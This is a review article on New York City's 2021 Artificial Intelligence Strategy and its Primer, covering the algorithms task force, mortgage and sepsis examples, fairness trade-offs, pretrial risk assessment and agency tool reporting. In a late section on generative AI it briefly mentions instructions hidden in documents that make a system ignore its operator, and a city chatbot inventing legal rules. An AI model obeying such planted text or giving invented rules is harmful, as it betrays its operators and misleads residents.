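# New York City's 2021 Artificial Intelligence Strategy

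## How the strategy was made and what it was meant to do

*The New York City Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021) is a 116-page policy document on how the city should use, buy, govern and prepare for artificial intelligence (AI). The NYC Mayor's Office of the Chief Technology Officer (NYC CTO) published it on 13 October 2021. The main text describes AI and the city's AI businesses, universities and agencies. It then gives findings in five policy areas and ends with a page of near-term commitments. A supplement, the Primer, explains machine learning and its ethics to officials. Mayor Bill de Blasio's term ended eleven weeks after publication, so carrying out nearly all of the strategy would depend on the next mayor.

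NYC CTO called the strategy "a first step, not a comprehensive answer". It was meant to give decision-makers an accurate account of the technology, a sketch of who in the city had a stake in it, and some idea of where the city government might act. The chief technology officer, John Paul Farmer, and the office's director of AI, Neal Parikh, told the news site StateScoop that they had written it for city government executives (*New York CTO publishes AI strategy guide*).

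### The offices and the earlier attempts

By 2021, the city had been arguing about government algorithms for more than three years. Local Law 49 of 2018 required the mayor to convene a task force on automated decision systems, which is software that makes agency decisions or helps make them. The AI Now Institute criticized the task force in a 2019 "shadow report", *Confronting Black Boxes*, but credited New York with being the first American jurisdiction to create one.

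The task force, whose recommendations were advisory, had seventeen members and three co-chairs, who came from city agencies (including the police), universities and advocacy groups. They worked for eighteen months and gathered more than 400 recommendations, but never agreed on what they were studying. The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) conceded in its final report that the law's definition was so broad that it might include a spreadsheet that adds numbers. Some members wanted to keep the broad definition so that nothing escaped review, while others thought it would make any recommendation unworkable. Members reviewed only four real examples of agency systems, and they complained that the lack of a "shared language" had slowed their work.

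One of those recommendations was to create a central body to manage such systems. On 19 November 2019, *Executive Order No. 50* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2019) created the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer (AMPO) inside the Mayor's Office of Operations. The officer's duties included setting principles for agencies, designing criteria for identifying the tools that most needed attention, collecting agencies' reports on the tools they used, and handling complaints from people who believed an agency's tool had harmed them. Every agency head had to name a liaison. The chief technology officer had a seat on the steering committee but did not run the work.

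AMPO dealt with "algorithmic tools", a category that partly overlaps with AI. Some algorithmic tools use no AI, and some AI systems fall outside the city's reporting rules. So when NYC CTO began writing about AI in general, AMPO was already in charge of the part that most directly affected agencies' decisions.

De Blasio had appointed a chief technology officer in 2014, as an earlier holder of the post recalled in the World Economic Forum's *Will technology not only make our cities smarter, but more equal too?* (2016). By 2021 NYC CTO worked on broadband, digital services, innovation and what it called "Emerging Tech & Society". The office was small. Its *2021 Impact Report* (2021) shows a team of twenty-four, and only Parikh's title mentions AI. The city government at the time had over 330,000 employees and almost 150 agencies and offices, which NYC CTO could advise and bring together but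 did not direct.

The AI strategy also had a template in *The New York City Internet of Things Strategy* (2021), which the same office had published on 4 March 2021 and which covered networked sensors and other connected devices. That document surveyed the technology and its local "ecosystem", based its approach on digital rights and listed near-term actions, much as the AI strategy would seven months later. The office preferred to consult experts before publication and reach out more widely afterwards. A progress report from the City of New York has one appendix for the "voices" that shaped the Internet of Things strategy and another for the organisations that the city engaged after its release.

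### What the strategy meant by AI

NYC CTO defined AI as an umbrella term for technologies, sophisticated and simple, that make "predictions, inferences, recommendations, or decisions with data", among other things. It warned that people often use the word more for marketing than for description. In practice, it wrote, AI now mostly means machine learning, which it glossed as a way to write "software by example". Programmers turn to it when they cannot spell out the rules for a task but can collect examples of the task done correctly. They give the computer four things:

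- a description of the task;
- data, in the form of examples of correct results;
- a "model", which is a mathematical statement of assumptions about how the data relate to the task;
- a learning algorithm, which tells the computer how to improve by trial and error.

The result is a trained model that guesses the answer for new cases, such as whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog.

A footnote narrows this further to "supervised learning", which is machine learning from examples labelled with the right answers. That was a sensible choice in 2021, when the systems a city agency was likely to encounter flagged unusual bills, scored cases or recognised images. The general definition is loose enough to cover the text and image generators that spread from late 2022, but the explanation beneath it better fits software that classifies and predicts.

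The definition was broad, and the task force had run into serious trouble over the breadth of its own. But there was little reason to dispute the limits of NYC CTO's definition, because no agency had to report a system, or stop using one, for meeting it.

"Digital rights" is the strategy's name for a group of principles that includes privacy, accountability, trust, transparency, and fairness and non-discrimination. Other local governments used the phrase too, and New York belonged to a network of them called the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights, as Wray (2021) noted in *New York launches strategy for ethical AI*. The strategy alone does not give residents rights they could enforce in court. NYC CTO acknowledged that nearly everybody agrees on the principles, but few know what they require in a given project, and they often conflict. For instance, testing a system for discrimination may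 mean collecting data on race or disability that a strict view of privacy would leave uncollected.

The last central term is the "AI ecosystem", meaning everyone who works in AI, trains for it, builds it, buys it, uses it, governs it or feels its effects. NYC CTO called such an ecosystem healthy when a broad mix of people and organisations work together for well-being, fairness and opportunity. In a healthy ecosystem, decision-makers understand the technology, government and private users apply it responsibly, small firms have a fair chance to take part, and residents have protection from harm and ways to hold institutions to account. The idea is useful because it stops a city from treating AI as a matter for its computer departments alone. But NYC CTO attached no measure to any of these conditions and put off making a detailed map of the local ecosystem, so nobody could later check whether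 New York's had become healthier.

The strategy left out military uses, international policy and the regulation of large consumer internet platforms because the office considered them beyond a city's powers. The office acknowledged that misinformation on those platforms mattered locally, for elections and public health, but judged that the current debate was federal or international. It also left out physical robots, which it considered too complex to cover properly. It excluded artificial general intelligence, which it described as AI that fully emulates a person, because it was still theoretical.

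Of these exclusions, the one for robots is the hardest to defend on local grounds. A city has power over what its police buy, and Wray (2023), in *New York sets out an action plan on artificial intelligence*, recalled that the police department's robot dog was among the uses of AI that had raised concerns in the city.

### Whom the office consulted

The strategy names no individual author. Farmer signed the opening message and, with Parikh, explained the document to journalists. NYC CTO interviewed or consulted over twenty city agencies and over thirty organisations outside government. Inside government, it spoke to agency heads, technology chiefs, data staff and programme managers. Farmer told StateScoop that the conversations covered which applications the city could use and how it might change its purchasing for AI. The five policy areas came out of these talks, but the strategy seldom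 identifies who held which view. For example, a passage on procurement credits "several agency representatives" with the idea of central help for agencies that buy AI.

A closing list, Supplement B, gives the names. The twenty-six city bodies on it include AMPO, Cyber Command, the departments of education, finance, health and transportation, the Commission on Human Rights and the police department. The thirty-three outside names fall mostly into a few groups:

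- universities and their research centres, including the City University of New York, Columbia, Cornell Tech, three centres at New York University, and others in Princeton, Berkeley, Chicago and Austin;
- large technology companies (Google, Microsoft, Facebook's AI laboratory and a Twitter team that worked on machine learning ethics);
- small firms, six of them listed after a group for technology businesses owned by women or members of minorities;
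- research, advocacy and civic technology groups such as AI Now, Data & Society, Data for Black Lives, BetaNYC and Silicon Harlem.

NYC CTO added that a place on the list did not imply endorsement.

Supplement B does not list the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York civil rights group that had campaigned against police use of facial recognition. It and six other organisations, including the Legal Aid Society, the Brennan Center for Justice and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, had sent comments to the task force in 2019, but only AI Now is on the list. The list also has no labour union, although work and jobs make up much of one policy area. The critics of AI who are listed are mainly researchers, and groups that represent defendants, tenants or employees in disputes over these systems are largely missing. Supplement B does not explain any absence or show whether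 the office invited someone who declined.

Seven people contributed to the text or reviewed it in detail: Meg Young, Eric Corbett, Hanna Wallach, Stefaan Verhulst, S. Craig Watkins, Brandie Nonnecke and Chris Riley. Their expert help with the draft was valuable, but it was not independent review. The office's *2021 Impact Report* thanks Young and Corbett among the fellows, interns and volunteers who had joined its team, and Nonnecke directed a Berkeley policy laboratory that is on the list of organisations consulted.

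NYC CTO consulted experts but not the public while drafting the strategy, and did not claim otherwise. Its account of the drafting mentions no hearing or comment period. The task force, by contrast, had held two public forums and then community sessions across the five boroughs, including one with a tenants' association. The strategy offered a web address for comments and a commitment that the city "will conduct a public engagement process on this Strategy", with no date. The lack of earlier engagement is somewhat awkward, because the Primer tells officials that decisions should be made with the public and not just for it. Consulting experts before residents is defensible for a document meant to teach executives the basics, but it was risky because the administration had only eleven weeks left to hear from residents.

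### Legal standing

The strategy contains no regulations, contrary to the headline of a business newspaper's report on the launch, *To stem abuse, city launches regulations for an artificial intelligence–powered New York* (Deffenbaugh, 2021). A note at the front makes the strategy subject to existing laws and procurement rules, reserves the city's right to "postpone, cancel, or amend" it at any time, and disclaims liability for any costs that others incur because of it.

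The proposals are just as loosely worded. NYC CTO called its suggested actions "opportunities" and asked readers to treat them as "informed but illustrative". The closing commitments use the word "will" but have no deadlines or funding, and several are only to explore or consider something. The strategy gave no agency or company any new duties.

The 2019 order on algorithms was a stronger instrument than the strategy. It required agencies to cooperate with AMPO and set a date for the first public report. But in January 2022 the New York City Mayor's Office's *Executive Order 3* (2022) discontinued the post and gave its general task to the new Office of Technology and Innovation. A new mayor could have dropped the strategy without signing anything.

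### Other governments, and the claim to be first

NYC CTO pointed out that dozens of countries already had AI strategies, including Britain, France, Germany, Finland, China, Japan and India. It wrote most about the US National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. The act set up a coordinated federal programme to speed up AI research and use, with the aim of promoting prosperity and national security. It provided for a White House office, an advisory committee, a network of research institutes, a wider role for the federal standards agency and a study of AI's effects on work. NYC CTO wrote that New York had to engage in a similarly comprehensive way.

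The strategy covers a similar range of topics to the act but has little else in common with it. Unlike the act, a statute that created institutions, the strategy created none. A city also cannot fund a national research programme, but it buys software, runs schools and social services, and enforces its own consumer and human rights laws. The strategy is most useful where it deals with these activities.

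Other cities had taken narrower approaches. In September 2020, Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public algorithm registers, websites where residents can look up AI systems the city uses. New York's strategy describes only a handful of systems, as examples. The city's closer equivalent to a register was the public reporting by its Algorithms Management and Policy Officer. San Francisco had passed an ordinance on facial recognition, which New York's Mayor's Office of the Chief Technology Officer cited as a warning because San Francisco had to amend it after finding that it also banned ordinary smartphones with the technology built in. Barcelona's approach was the closest in form to New York's. It adopted a general municipal strategy for algorithms and data in April 2021, six months before New York.

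The strategy was New York's first on AI, as Wray reported, but not the first by any city worldwide. Government Technology, an American trade publication, called it the most extensive and proactive action on AI by a US city government, and Deffenbaugh called it the most comprehensive municipal effort yet. Those descriptions are more accurate, provided that "extensive" refers to the range of topics covered and not to any power over agencies. Nonnecke, who had reviewed the text and had every reason to be generous, called it only "one of the first city-level strategies" in a statement that Hendrix (2021) quoted in *The Sunday Show*. Two years later, Wray reported, the next administration presented its own AI Action Plan as the first of its kind for a major US city.

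## What the AI Primer taught city officials

The Primer takes up 31 pages, about a quarter of the strategy. NYC CTO first issued it separately in August 2021, as *The New York City Artificial Intelligence Primer*, and reprinted it almost unchanged in the strategy that October. It is mainly for technical, policy and other decision-makers who work in the city government or deal with it.

NYC CTO gave so much space to teaching because it thought officials needed to understand how AI systems work to make good policy about them and judge vendors' claims. People often exaggerated both the good and the harm AI could do. Cloud companies also sold ready-made tools, such as face detection for photographs, which engineers could use without knowing any machine learning. An agency could therefore easily acquire an AI system without having anyone who could tell whether it suited the job. Teaching was a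 sensible response, especially after the 2019 task force had complained that its members lacked a shared language, but it gave officials no power to make vendors answer their questions.

### The mortgage example

The Primer follows a lender that uses machine learning to help decide mortgage applications. The work has four stages, which practitioners call the AI lifecycle: formulating the problem, collecting and preparing data, building a model, and deploying and monitoring it. NYC CTO calls whoever does this work the "developer".

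The developer of a system that reviews loan applications first decides on its inputs and outputs. The inputs might be facts about the borrower, the loan and the property. The output could be a yes or no, or a score from 0 to 100 for the chance of repayment. It could also include a "maybe" that sends the application to a person. The developer must then define good performance. NYC CTO advised comparing a model with whatever it would replace, often a team of people, because a flawed system may still be an improvement.

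To support this point, NYC CTO wrote that lending models discriminate, but can be up to 40% less discriminatory than face-to-face lending. This figure needed qualification. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, a working paper by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019), found that algorithmic lenders discriminated 40% less in the interest rates they charged, but the Primer's example is about who gets a loan at all. NYC CTO cited the later journal version, whose abstract no longer has the figure. In that version, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) reported that the gap in rates was about the same at both kinds of lender for loans sold through Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies. The gap was smaller at the algorithmic lenders only for some federally insured loans.

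A project's success often depends on its data, and preparing that data can take most of the time and money. The lender needs past applications with known results, which practitioners call "ground truth". A new lender may have too few of them, and an old one may have them on paper. Somebody has to reconcile five-digit and nine-digit ZIP codes and correct the errors clerks made when typing up handwritten forms. The model may be much less accurate for a group if the records include very few people from it.

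A *proxy* is a value that stands in for something else. Lenders deliberately use credit scores as a proxy for how likely borrowers are to repay. Proxies can also be unintended. For example, ZIP code can stand in for race, partly because of redlining, the old practice of denying mortgages and other services to neighbourhoods based on who lived there.

NYC CTO passed too quickly over a problem with ground truth in its mortgage example. It suggested that the known result for each past application could be whether the lender approved it. But a model fitted to approvals will reproduce the loan officers' decisions, including their prejudices. Using repayment instead creates a different problem, because a lender never finds out whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The Primer warns generally that ground truth can be subjective, but does not apply this warning to mortgages.

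The model is a formula that combines the inputs with adjustable numbers. The numbers start at random values, and a learning algorithm changes them step by step to bring the formula's predictions closer to the known results. Some models have billions of them. Others are as simple as linear regression, which dates from the early 1800s and often works well.

A yes-or-no model, such as one that approves or refuses home loans, can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a loan it wrongly approves, which may leave the borrower with a debt they cannot repay. A *false negative* is a loan it wrongly refuses, which costs the lender revenue and makes it harder for the applicant to buy a home. A lender could avoid all false positives by refusing everyone, or all false negatives by approving everyone, so the developer has to decide how much each error matters.

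Developers count these errors on *validation data*, examples with known results that they kept out of training. A performance figure describes how a model did on one particular set of validation data, a point NYC CTO called critical. A vendor's claim that a system is "99% accurate" is therefore often incomplete or meaningless without further details. In an example that is not from the Primer, if 99 out of 100 borrowers repay, a program that approves everybody is 99% accurate but never catches a bad loan. An official should ask whose applications the vendor used for the test, how many errors of each kind the model made, and how well the present process does on the same cases.

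The last stage begins when the lender starts using the model. Its performance can decline as new cases stop resembling the training data, which practitioners call *drift*. For example, a rise in interest rates may change who applies for mortgages. If a New York company buys a model built on loans from Florida, the mismatch exists from the start. If the lender retrains the model on its own decisions, the model may approve more and more existing homeowners and shut out first-time buyers who would have repaid. The NYC CTO advised developers to monitor systems closely and make sure they can restore an earlier version that worked.

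### The sepsis model

NYC CTO's main example of a failed AI product was a model meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic, a large health-records company that the Primer does not name, sold the model to hospitals, and hundreds of them used it. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. According to a summary from NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, the model missed 1,709 of those cases, or 67%, even though it raised alerts for 18% of patients.

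Based on these figures, only about one alert in eight was right. Accuracy can also be a misleading measure of a model's usefulness. A program that never raised an alert would have been useless, yet it would have been correct for 93% of the hospitalisations, compared with roughly 80% for the real model.

Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, reported that the model sorted patients correctly by risk 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% on Epic's fact sheet. Guessing would score 50%. University of Michigan IHPI, in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, reported that one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The dispute was therefore largely about which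 patients should count as having sepsis, and this makes it an even better teaching case than NYC CTO realised.

The NYC CTO overstated the problem in writing that the sepsis prediction system does not work as it should "across the board". *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests ranged from 47%, which is worse than guessing, to a strong 83%, so the same product could be useless in one hospital and helpful in another.

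The second version of Epic's sepsis model is better, but its performance also varies between health systems. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It beat the first version in all of them. But when they set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. To reach 60%, one health system had to raise alerts at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or give its doctors far too many alerts. Wong and colleagues advised every hospital to test the model on its own patients, much the same lesson as the Primer's five years earlier. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

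### Why fairness has no single definition

NYC CTO used "fairness" to mean that a system should not discriminate by race, gender, age, disability or similar attributes. Leaving race and gender out of the inputs is easy but unlikely to prevent unequal results, because ZIP code and other proxies carry the same information. It can also stop the developer from using some technical corrections that need data on race and gender.

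Another standard, parity, requires the lender to approve the same percentage of each group. A lender could also aim to narrow the racial gap in homeownership. NYC CTO wrote that there are dozens of definitions of fairness, and that a system can be fair by one and unfair by another.

An invented example, not from the Primer, shows why better technology cannot remove the conflict. Two groups of 500 people apply for loans, and 400 people in group A and 300 in group B would repay. Two lenders can predict repayment perfectly. The first approves exactly the people who would repay. The second must approve 70% of each group, and starts with those who would repay.

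| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Would repay | 400 | 300 |
| Approved by perfect prediction | 400 (80%) | 300 (60%) |
| Approved under parity | 350 (70%) | 350 (70%) |
| Good applicants refused under parity | 50 | 0 |
| Loans not repaid under parity | 0 | 50 |

Both lenders make 700 loans. The first makes no mistakes, but approves group A far more often. The second treats the groups equally by one measure, but refuses 50 people in group A who would have repaid and lends to 50 in group B who will not repay. Those group B borrowers may be worse off for having the loan. But group B's lower repayment rate may result from past discrimination in jobs, housing or credit, and a lender that takes the rate as given helps preserve the gap. Better prediction cannot settle the choice between the two lenders, because the first already predicts repayment perfectly.

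NYC CTO was therefore right that choosing a standard is a policy decision and not a purely technical one. But the law already limits that choice in its mortgage example. Bartlett and colleagues explain that US fair-lending law forbids credit decisions that disparately affect minority borrowers on grounds unrelated to creditworthiness. A lender using the perfect predictor would have a strong defence, because its unequal approvals depend on repayment alone. NYC CTO named the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as laws that may define fairness, but did not say which of the lending standards it discussed they would allow.

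Unfair results may have causes that aren't directly related to race. The Primer describes a hypothetical model that reads scans from one manufacturer's machines better than scans from another's. If poorer hospitals own the second kind of machine, their patients get worse diagnoses. Developers can find such problems through "disaggregated evaluation", which means measuring performance separately for each group of people or machines. An average for all patients could hide the difference.

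### Accountability, people and privacy

The Primer defines accountability as being answerable for what an AI system produces or causes. At a minimum, an organisation can tell people that it uses an AI system, though even this has been controversial in patient care. It can also publish information about the data and the model, choose a simpler model that people can understand, or tell a rejected applicant that a higher income would have led to approval.

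Most of this is really transparency. The Primer does not say who should answer for a bad decision, how a resident could appeal or what remedy they might get. A footnote in the main strategy mentions being able to contest decisions, but the Primer does not develop the idea. This is a serious omission in a guide to government systems, because an explanation is of limited use to someone who cannot get the decision changed.

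NYC CTO was more persuasive about the people who work with a model, whom it considered part of the system. If loan officers can overrule the model, the lender has to evaluate the decisions they and the model produce together. Having a human reviewer doesn't guarantee good decisions, because the officers' judgment also depends on their training and on how the screen presents the model's output. An officer may react quite differently to a red or green light than to a risk score with five decimal places.

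NYC CTO also saw an advantage in having to tell a computer how much weight to give each kind of error. Loan officers and admissions staff have always made such trade-offs, but they seldom had to write them down. Once someone has written them down, others can examine and change them.

Disaggregated evaluation also brings fairness into conflict with privacy, because it needs sensitive data such as race. Practitioners cited the lack of such data as one of the main obstacles to fairer systems. A developer may also have to collect more data from the people whom the model already serves badly. NYC CTO listed ways to ease the conflict, including using artificial data, removing identifying details and signing confidentiality agreements. It gave no rule for cases where these are not enough, and concluded that none of the digital rights is "a universal good".

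### 412 Food Rescue, and who decides

NYC CTO used 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, as an example of how to involve the public in such choices. The charity's volunteers take surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that distribute it. Its staff chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending more food to needier places would mean longer drives for the volunteers.

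In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with 23 of the charity's staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation, given facts such as travel time and local poverty. A machine learning program used each participant's answers to model their priorities. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, and those who finished the process chose whichever version represented them better.

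For each donation, each model's ranking of the possible recipients then counted as a vote. Recipients got points by position, so with ten candidates the top choice got nine points and the last got none. A member of staff made the final choice from a list of recommendations, with the highest-scoring organisation first. In a test on past donations, the method spread food more fairly than the human dispatchers had, without making journeys longer.

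NYC CTO presented this as a success, which it largely was, but left out how the votes were divided. Participants thought some groups should have more say than others. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors, Lee and colleagues report. The three staff members who took part therefore held nearly half the votes. The people who ate the food had no votes. For privacy reasons, the researchers had no contact details for them and let the recipient organisations' staff speak for them. NYC CTO also wrote that stakeholders found the system fair "after system implementation", but they gave their opinions after trying it on a researcher's laptop.

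*What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, a paper on software that assigns pupils to schools, also objects to the method itself, arguing that adding up individual preferences may hold back social justice. Ranking the options doesn't let people say that the options are wrong. In Pittsburgh, participants could weigh poverty against distance, but the charity had already decided that it wanted an algorithm. Under the Primer's stricter test, a developer who consults people must be willing to change or even cancel the project.

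The Pittsburgh project at least settled how many votes each group had and who made the final choice, but the Primer settles neither for the city. NYC CTO wrote that developers should often bring in stakeholders and experts from several fields rather than choose a fairness standard alone, but that the developer may have to choose where no law defines fairness. It did not assign the decision to an agency head, the mayor, the City Council or AMPO. Building a model always involves treating some errors as worse than others, even if nobody has discussed them, so if no public official makes the decision, the vendor's engineers will make it by default.

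### What carries over to generative AI

Although the Primer covers only supervised learning, many of its lessons apply to text generators. An agency should find out what a vendor's test measured, compare the product with the service it would replace, and check how well it works for different groups, such as people who write in Spanish or Chinese. It should also retest the product when the vendor changes the underlying model. The 2026 sepsis study concerned a predictive model, but its advice to test locally is at least as relevant to a chatbot, which handles a much wider range of requests.

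The Primer's method of counting errors is harder to apply to chatbots. A mortgage model gives a yes-or-no answer, and the lender can later compare many of its answers with what happened. A chatbot's reply to a question about housing law may be mostly right and still contain an invented rule, a problem the city later had with its own chatbot. Often no single correct reply exists for comparison, and fluent writing makes mistakes harder to notice. The agency needs people who know the subject to read sample replies and judge which errors could hurt someone.

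Generative systems also bring security and legal problems that the Primer does not address. Someone can hide instructions in a document or web page that make a system ignore its operator's orders. Employees can paste confidential records into an outside company's chatbot. Writers and artists dispute the use of their work as training data. Newer systems can also send messages or change files, so a mistake may take effect before anyone reads it. The Primer does warn briefly that outsiders can sometimes extract information about the training data from a finished model. That warning has become more important because text generators can repeat passages from their training data word for word.

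## What the strategy found and proposed in its five areas

NYC CTO grouped its findings under five headings: data infrastructure; the city's own applications of AI; governance; partnerships; and business, education and the workforce. Under each, it described what it had learned, gave examples and listed opportunities. Many of the examples are projects city agencies were already running.

### Data infrastructure

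The city collected a great deal of data, but agencies recorded it in ways that made it hard to combine. NYC CTO's clearest example is the building identification number, a code that the city creates but that only some agencies used in their records. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether buildings with many heating complaints also have more fires. If both sets of records include the number, a simple program can match them. If they include only addresses, written as "12 W 8 St" in one set and "12 West Eighth Street" in the other, the analyst has to write rules for matching them and check the doubtful cases by hand. Names are also hard to match when one agency stores them in a single field and another splits them in two.

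In a footnote, NYC CTO cited a 2013 report by a city working group on building numbers, so the city had known about the problem for at least eight years. More advice was unlikely to solve it, because someone had to make agencies change their records. NYC CTO did not say who would do that.

The way an agency collects data can also leave people out. NYC CTO warned that an online-only survey might miss the nearly 40% of New Yorkers with insufficient internet access. But that figure includes people who had home or mobile broadband but not both. Such a survey would be most likely to miss the 18% who had neither.

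Every agency had already signed a master agreement with standard privacy and security terms, which it could attach to new data-sharing projects. The Department of Finance had used three-dimensional laser maps to find new construction that its assessors and the permit records had missed. It estimated that each new set of maps might lead to about $10 million in changes to property assessments, not taxes.

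NYC CTO saw the main opportunity in a citywide data strategy, with a central framework and consistent plans for each agency. It also suggested shared guidance on common problems, such as whether agencies can safely put sensitive records on a commercial cloud service. It advised agencies to hire data engineers, who make data usable, before data scientists or AI specialists, who depend on that work. It called the reverse order "a very common mistake". This is some of the best advice in the strategy, because clean and consistent records are useful even to an agency that never adopts AI.

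### City applications

NYC CTO found many promising uses for AI in city government, but concluded that most agencies would need help to identify and assess them. The strategy's two most detailed examples are a model that checks energy bills and an assessment used to advise judges on releasing people before trial.

The Department of Citywide Administrative Services pays the city's electricity, gas and steam bills, more than 15,000 of them a month. Some contain irregular charges, but staff cannot check every bill closely, and the billing rules have too many special cases to program by hand. The department therefore trained a machine learning model on millions of past bills, along with weather data and facts about each building, such as its age, size and use. The model predicts what each new bill should be. If the real amount differs from the prediction by more than 10%, the system sends the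 bill to a person for review.

The department received $4.5 million in refunds in 2020 and 2021, from just over 100 billing errors. This is the strongest evidence of a benefit in the strategy. A false alarm takes up only a reviewer's time, but NYC CTO did not report how many there were. It also did not report how much the department's earlier checks had recovered, though its own Primer advises comparing a model with whatever it replaces. The method can also miss costly errors. A 9% overcharge on a very large bill can cost more than a 50% overcharge on a small one, but a reviewer would check only the small bill. And because the model was trained on past bills, it may treat a long-standing overcharge as normal.

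The other example affects people's liberty. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency, a nonprofit under contract to the city, interviews people after arrest and before arraignment, their first appearance before a judge. It uses their answers and criminal records to estimate how likely they are to return to court. The judge may then release them on their promise to return (release on recognizance) or order supervision, bail or detention.

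In *Updating the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Release Assessment*, Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York (2020) described how they rebuilt the assessment from about a million arrest records. They built candidate models on half of the cases from 2009 to 2013, compared them on half of the cases from 2014, and used the rest of the 2014 cases for the final measurements. The finished tool is a points score that anyone in court can recalculate by hand. The score and the severity of the charge together produce one of three recommendations: release on recognizance, consider all options, or do not release on recognizance.

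NYC CTO reported that judges had previously released 65% of defendants without conditions, while the new assessment would recommend 89% for release. The second figure counts recommendations, so the gap doesn't measure a rise in actual releases. NYC CTO added that following the tool would not lead to any "projected increase" in missed court appearances. Court records can't show whether people kept in jail would have returned to court, so the researchers estimated those outcomes with a statistical model.

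The courts began using the new assessment in November 2019 (Peterson, 2020, *CJA's Updated Release Assessment*). In January 2020, a state law ended money bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies. A simple comparison of release rates before and after the change of tool would therefore be weak evidence of the tool's effect.

Later evidence suggests that judges often did not follow the tool's recommendations. In *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025) studied 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release on recognizance for 88% of the defendants. When it did, judges granted it in 83% of misdemeanour cases, 51% of non-violent felony cases and 30% of violent felony cases. Goh and colleagues could not tell whether the judges had considered the recommendations.

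Of the people whom the tool recommended for release and judges released, 90% attended every court date. This is encouraging but does not confirm the projection, because judges may have kept in jail the people least likely to return to court.

NYC CTO also concluded from this example that such systems can successfully mitigate human bias. Goh and colleagues found that the tool recommended release at similar rates for Black (87%), Hispanic (88%) and white (85%) defendants. But in violent felony cases where the tool recommended release, judges granted it to 43% of white defendants and only 26% of Black defendants. This gap of 17 percentage points shrank to nine after the researchers controlled for other factors. The new assessment may have made the tool's advice fairer, but NYC CTO had no evidence yet that judges were deciding more fairly as a result.

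Other uses varied widely. Cyber Command, which defends the city's computer networks, used machine learning to look for suspicious activity among more than 11 billion events a day. A research project led by New York University put sensors on streets and trained them to distinguish jackhammers, sirens, music and other noises, so that inspectors could target the places with the worst noise.

NYC CTO suggested that a varied group of agencies review their own work for possible uses of AI, and that a central team help judge the proposals. Staff who had already built systems could write a practical guide for other agencies, including advice on persuading managers and budget officials. NYC CTO also wanted agencies to learn the standard machine learning software, most of which is free.

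### Governance

The city's main source of public information about its systems was the Algorithms Management and Policy Officer (AMPO), whose *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting* (2020) lists sixteen algorithmic tools at nine agencies. To count as an algorithmic tool, a system had to use complex data analysis, support agency decisions and have a material effect on the public. Agencies had to report a tool only if it also used AI or machine learning, or handled personally identifying information.

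| Agency | What its tools did |
|---|---|
| Administration for Children's Services | Chose child protection investigations for extra review; chose which end-of-service meetings the agency would run itself |
| Civic Engagement Commission | Assigned interpreters to polling places |
| Consumer and Worker Protection | Planned inspectors' routes |
| Correction | Scored people in jail for their risk of violence, to help decide where to house them |
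| Education | Matched pupils to schools; rated teachers and principals on pupils' test results; rated them on observed performance |
| Fire Department | Scored buildings for fire risk; suggested hospitals for patients; set the search order for finding an ambulance |
| Health and Mental Hygiene | Searched Yelp reviews and tweets for signs of food poisoning |
| Police Department | Compared faces with arrest photographs; detected gunshots; looked for patterns among crimes |
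| Social Services | Scored applicants for help with avoiding homelessness |

Each entry explains what a tool is for and how it works. The Administration for Children's Services, for example, could give extra review to only about 3,000 of its 56,000 investigations a year, so it used a model to select those in which a child had the highest predicted risk of severe harm. The staff who handled the cases never saw the scores. The entries give no error rates, so a resident could learn from the list that the police used facial recognition, which was already controversial, but not how often it suggested the wrong person.

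The list was also far from a full inventory of the city's AI. Thirty-five of the 44 bodies that AMPO covered reported no tools, including Cyber Command and the department that checks energy bills. The list omitted the pretrial release assessment, even though it can affect whether someone goes to jail. AMPO did not explain the omission, but one possible reason is that a nonprofit runs the assessment for the courts. NYC CTO warned readers that its own examples might not meet AMPO's criteria. New York City listed 21 tools in the next year's report.

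Procurement matters for oversight because an agency usually has less control over a system it buys than over one it builds. NYC CTO reported the idea of an "AI rider", standard text that agencies could add to contracts to deal with malfunctioning or unethical systems. The idea was practical, since a small agency is unlikely to have a lawyer who specialises in AI. But NYC CTO did not draft the rider or say what it should require. A useful rider would at least let the agency see test results, retest the system after updates and end the contract if the system failed. One city office already asked vendors to explain the logic of their software in plain language.

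NYC CTO wanted agencies to keep reviewing AI systems after putting them into use, because a model can get worse as conditions change. Other technology rules often rely on a single review before launch. The office also proposed an internal working group, made up of agencies that buy AI and offices that make technology policy, to try out rules and revise them as it learned. It did not propose giving the group or anyone else the power to switch off a system that failed a review.

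The public could help choose uses for AI as well as design and govern the systems. NYC CTO noted that people had not yet agreed on good methods and said the city should experiment. That was fair in 2021, but even an experiment needs a rule for what happens when residents object, and NYC CTO didn't propose one.

### Partnerships

New York had plenty of AI researchers, but they and the city's agencies found it hard to work together. Outsiders could not easily see what the city needed or whom to approach. Approvals took a long time, and student projects had to fit the academic year.

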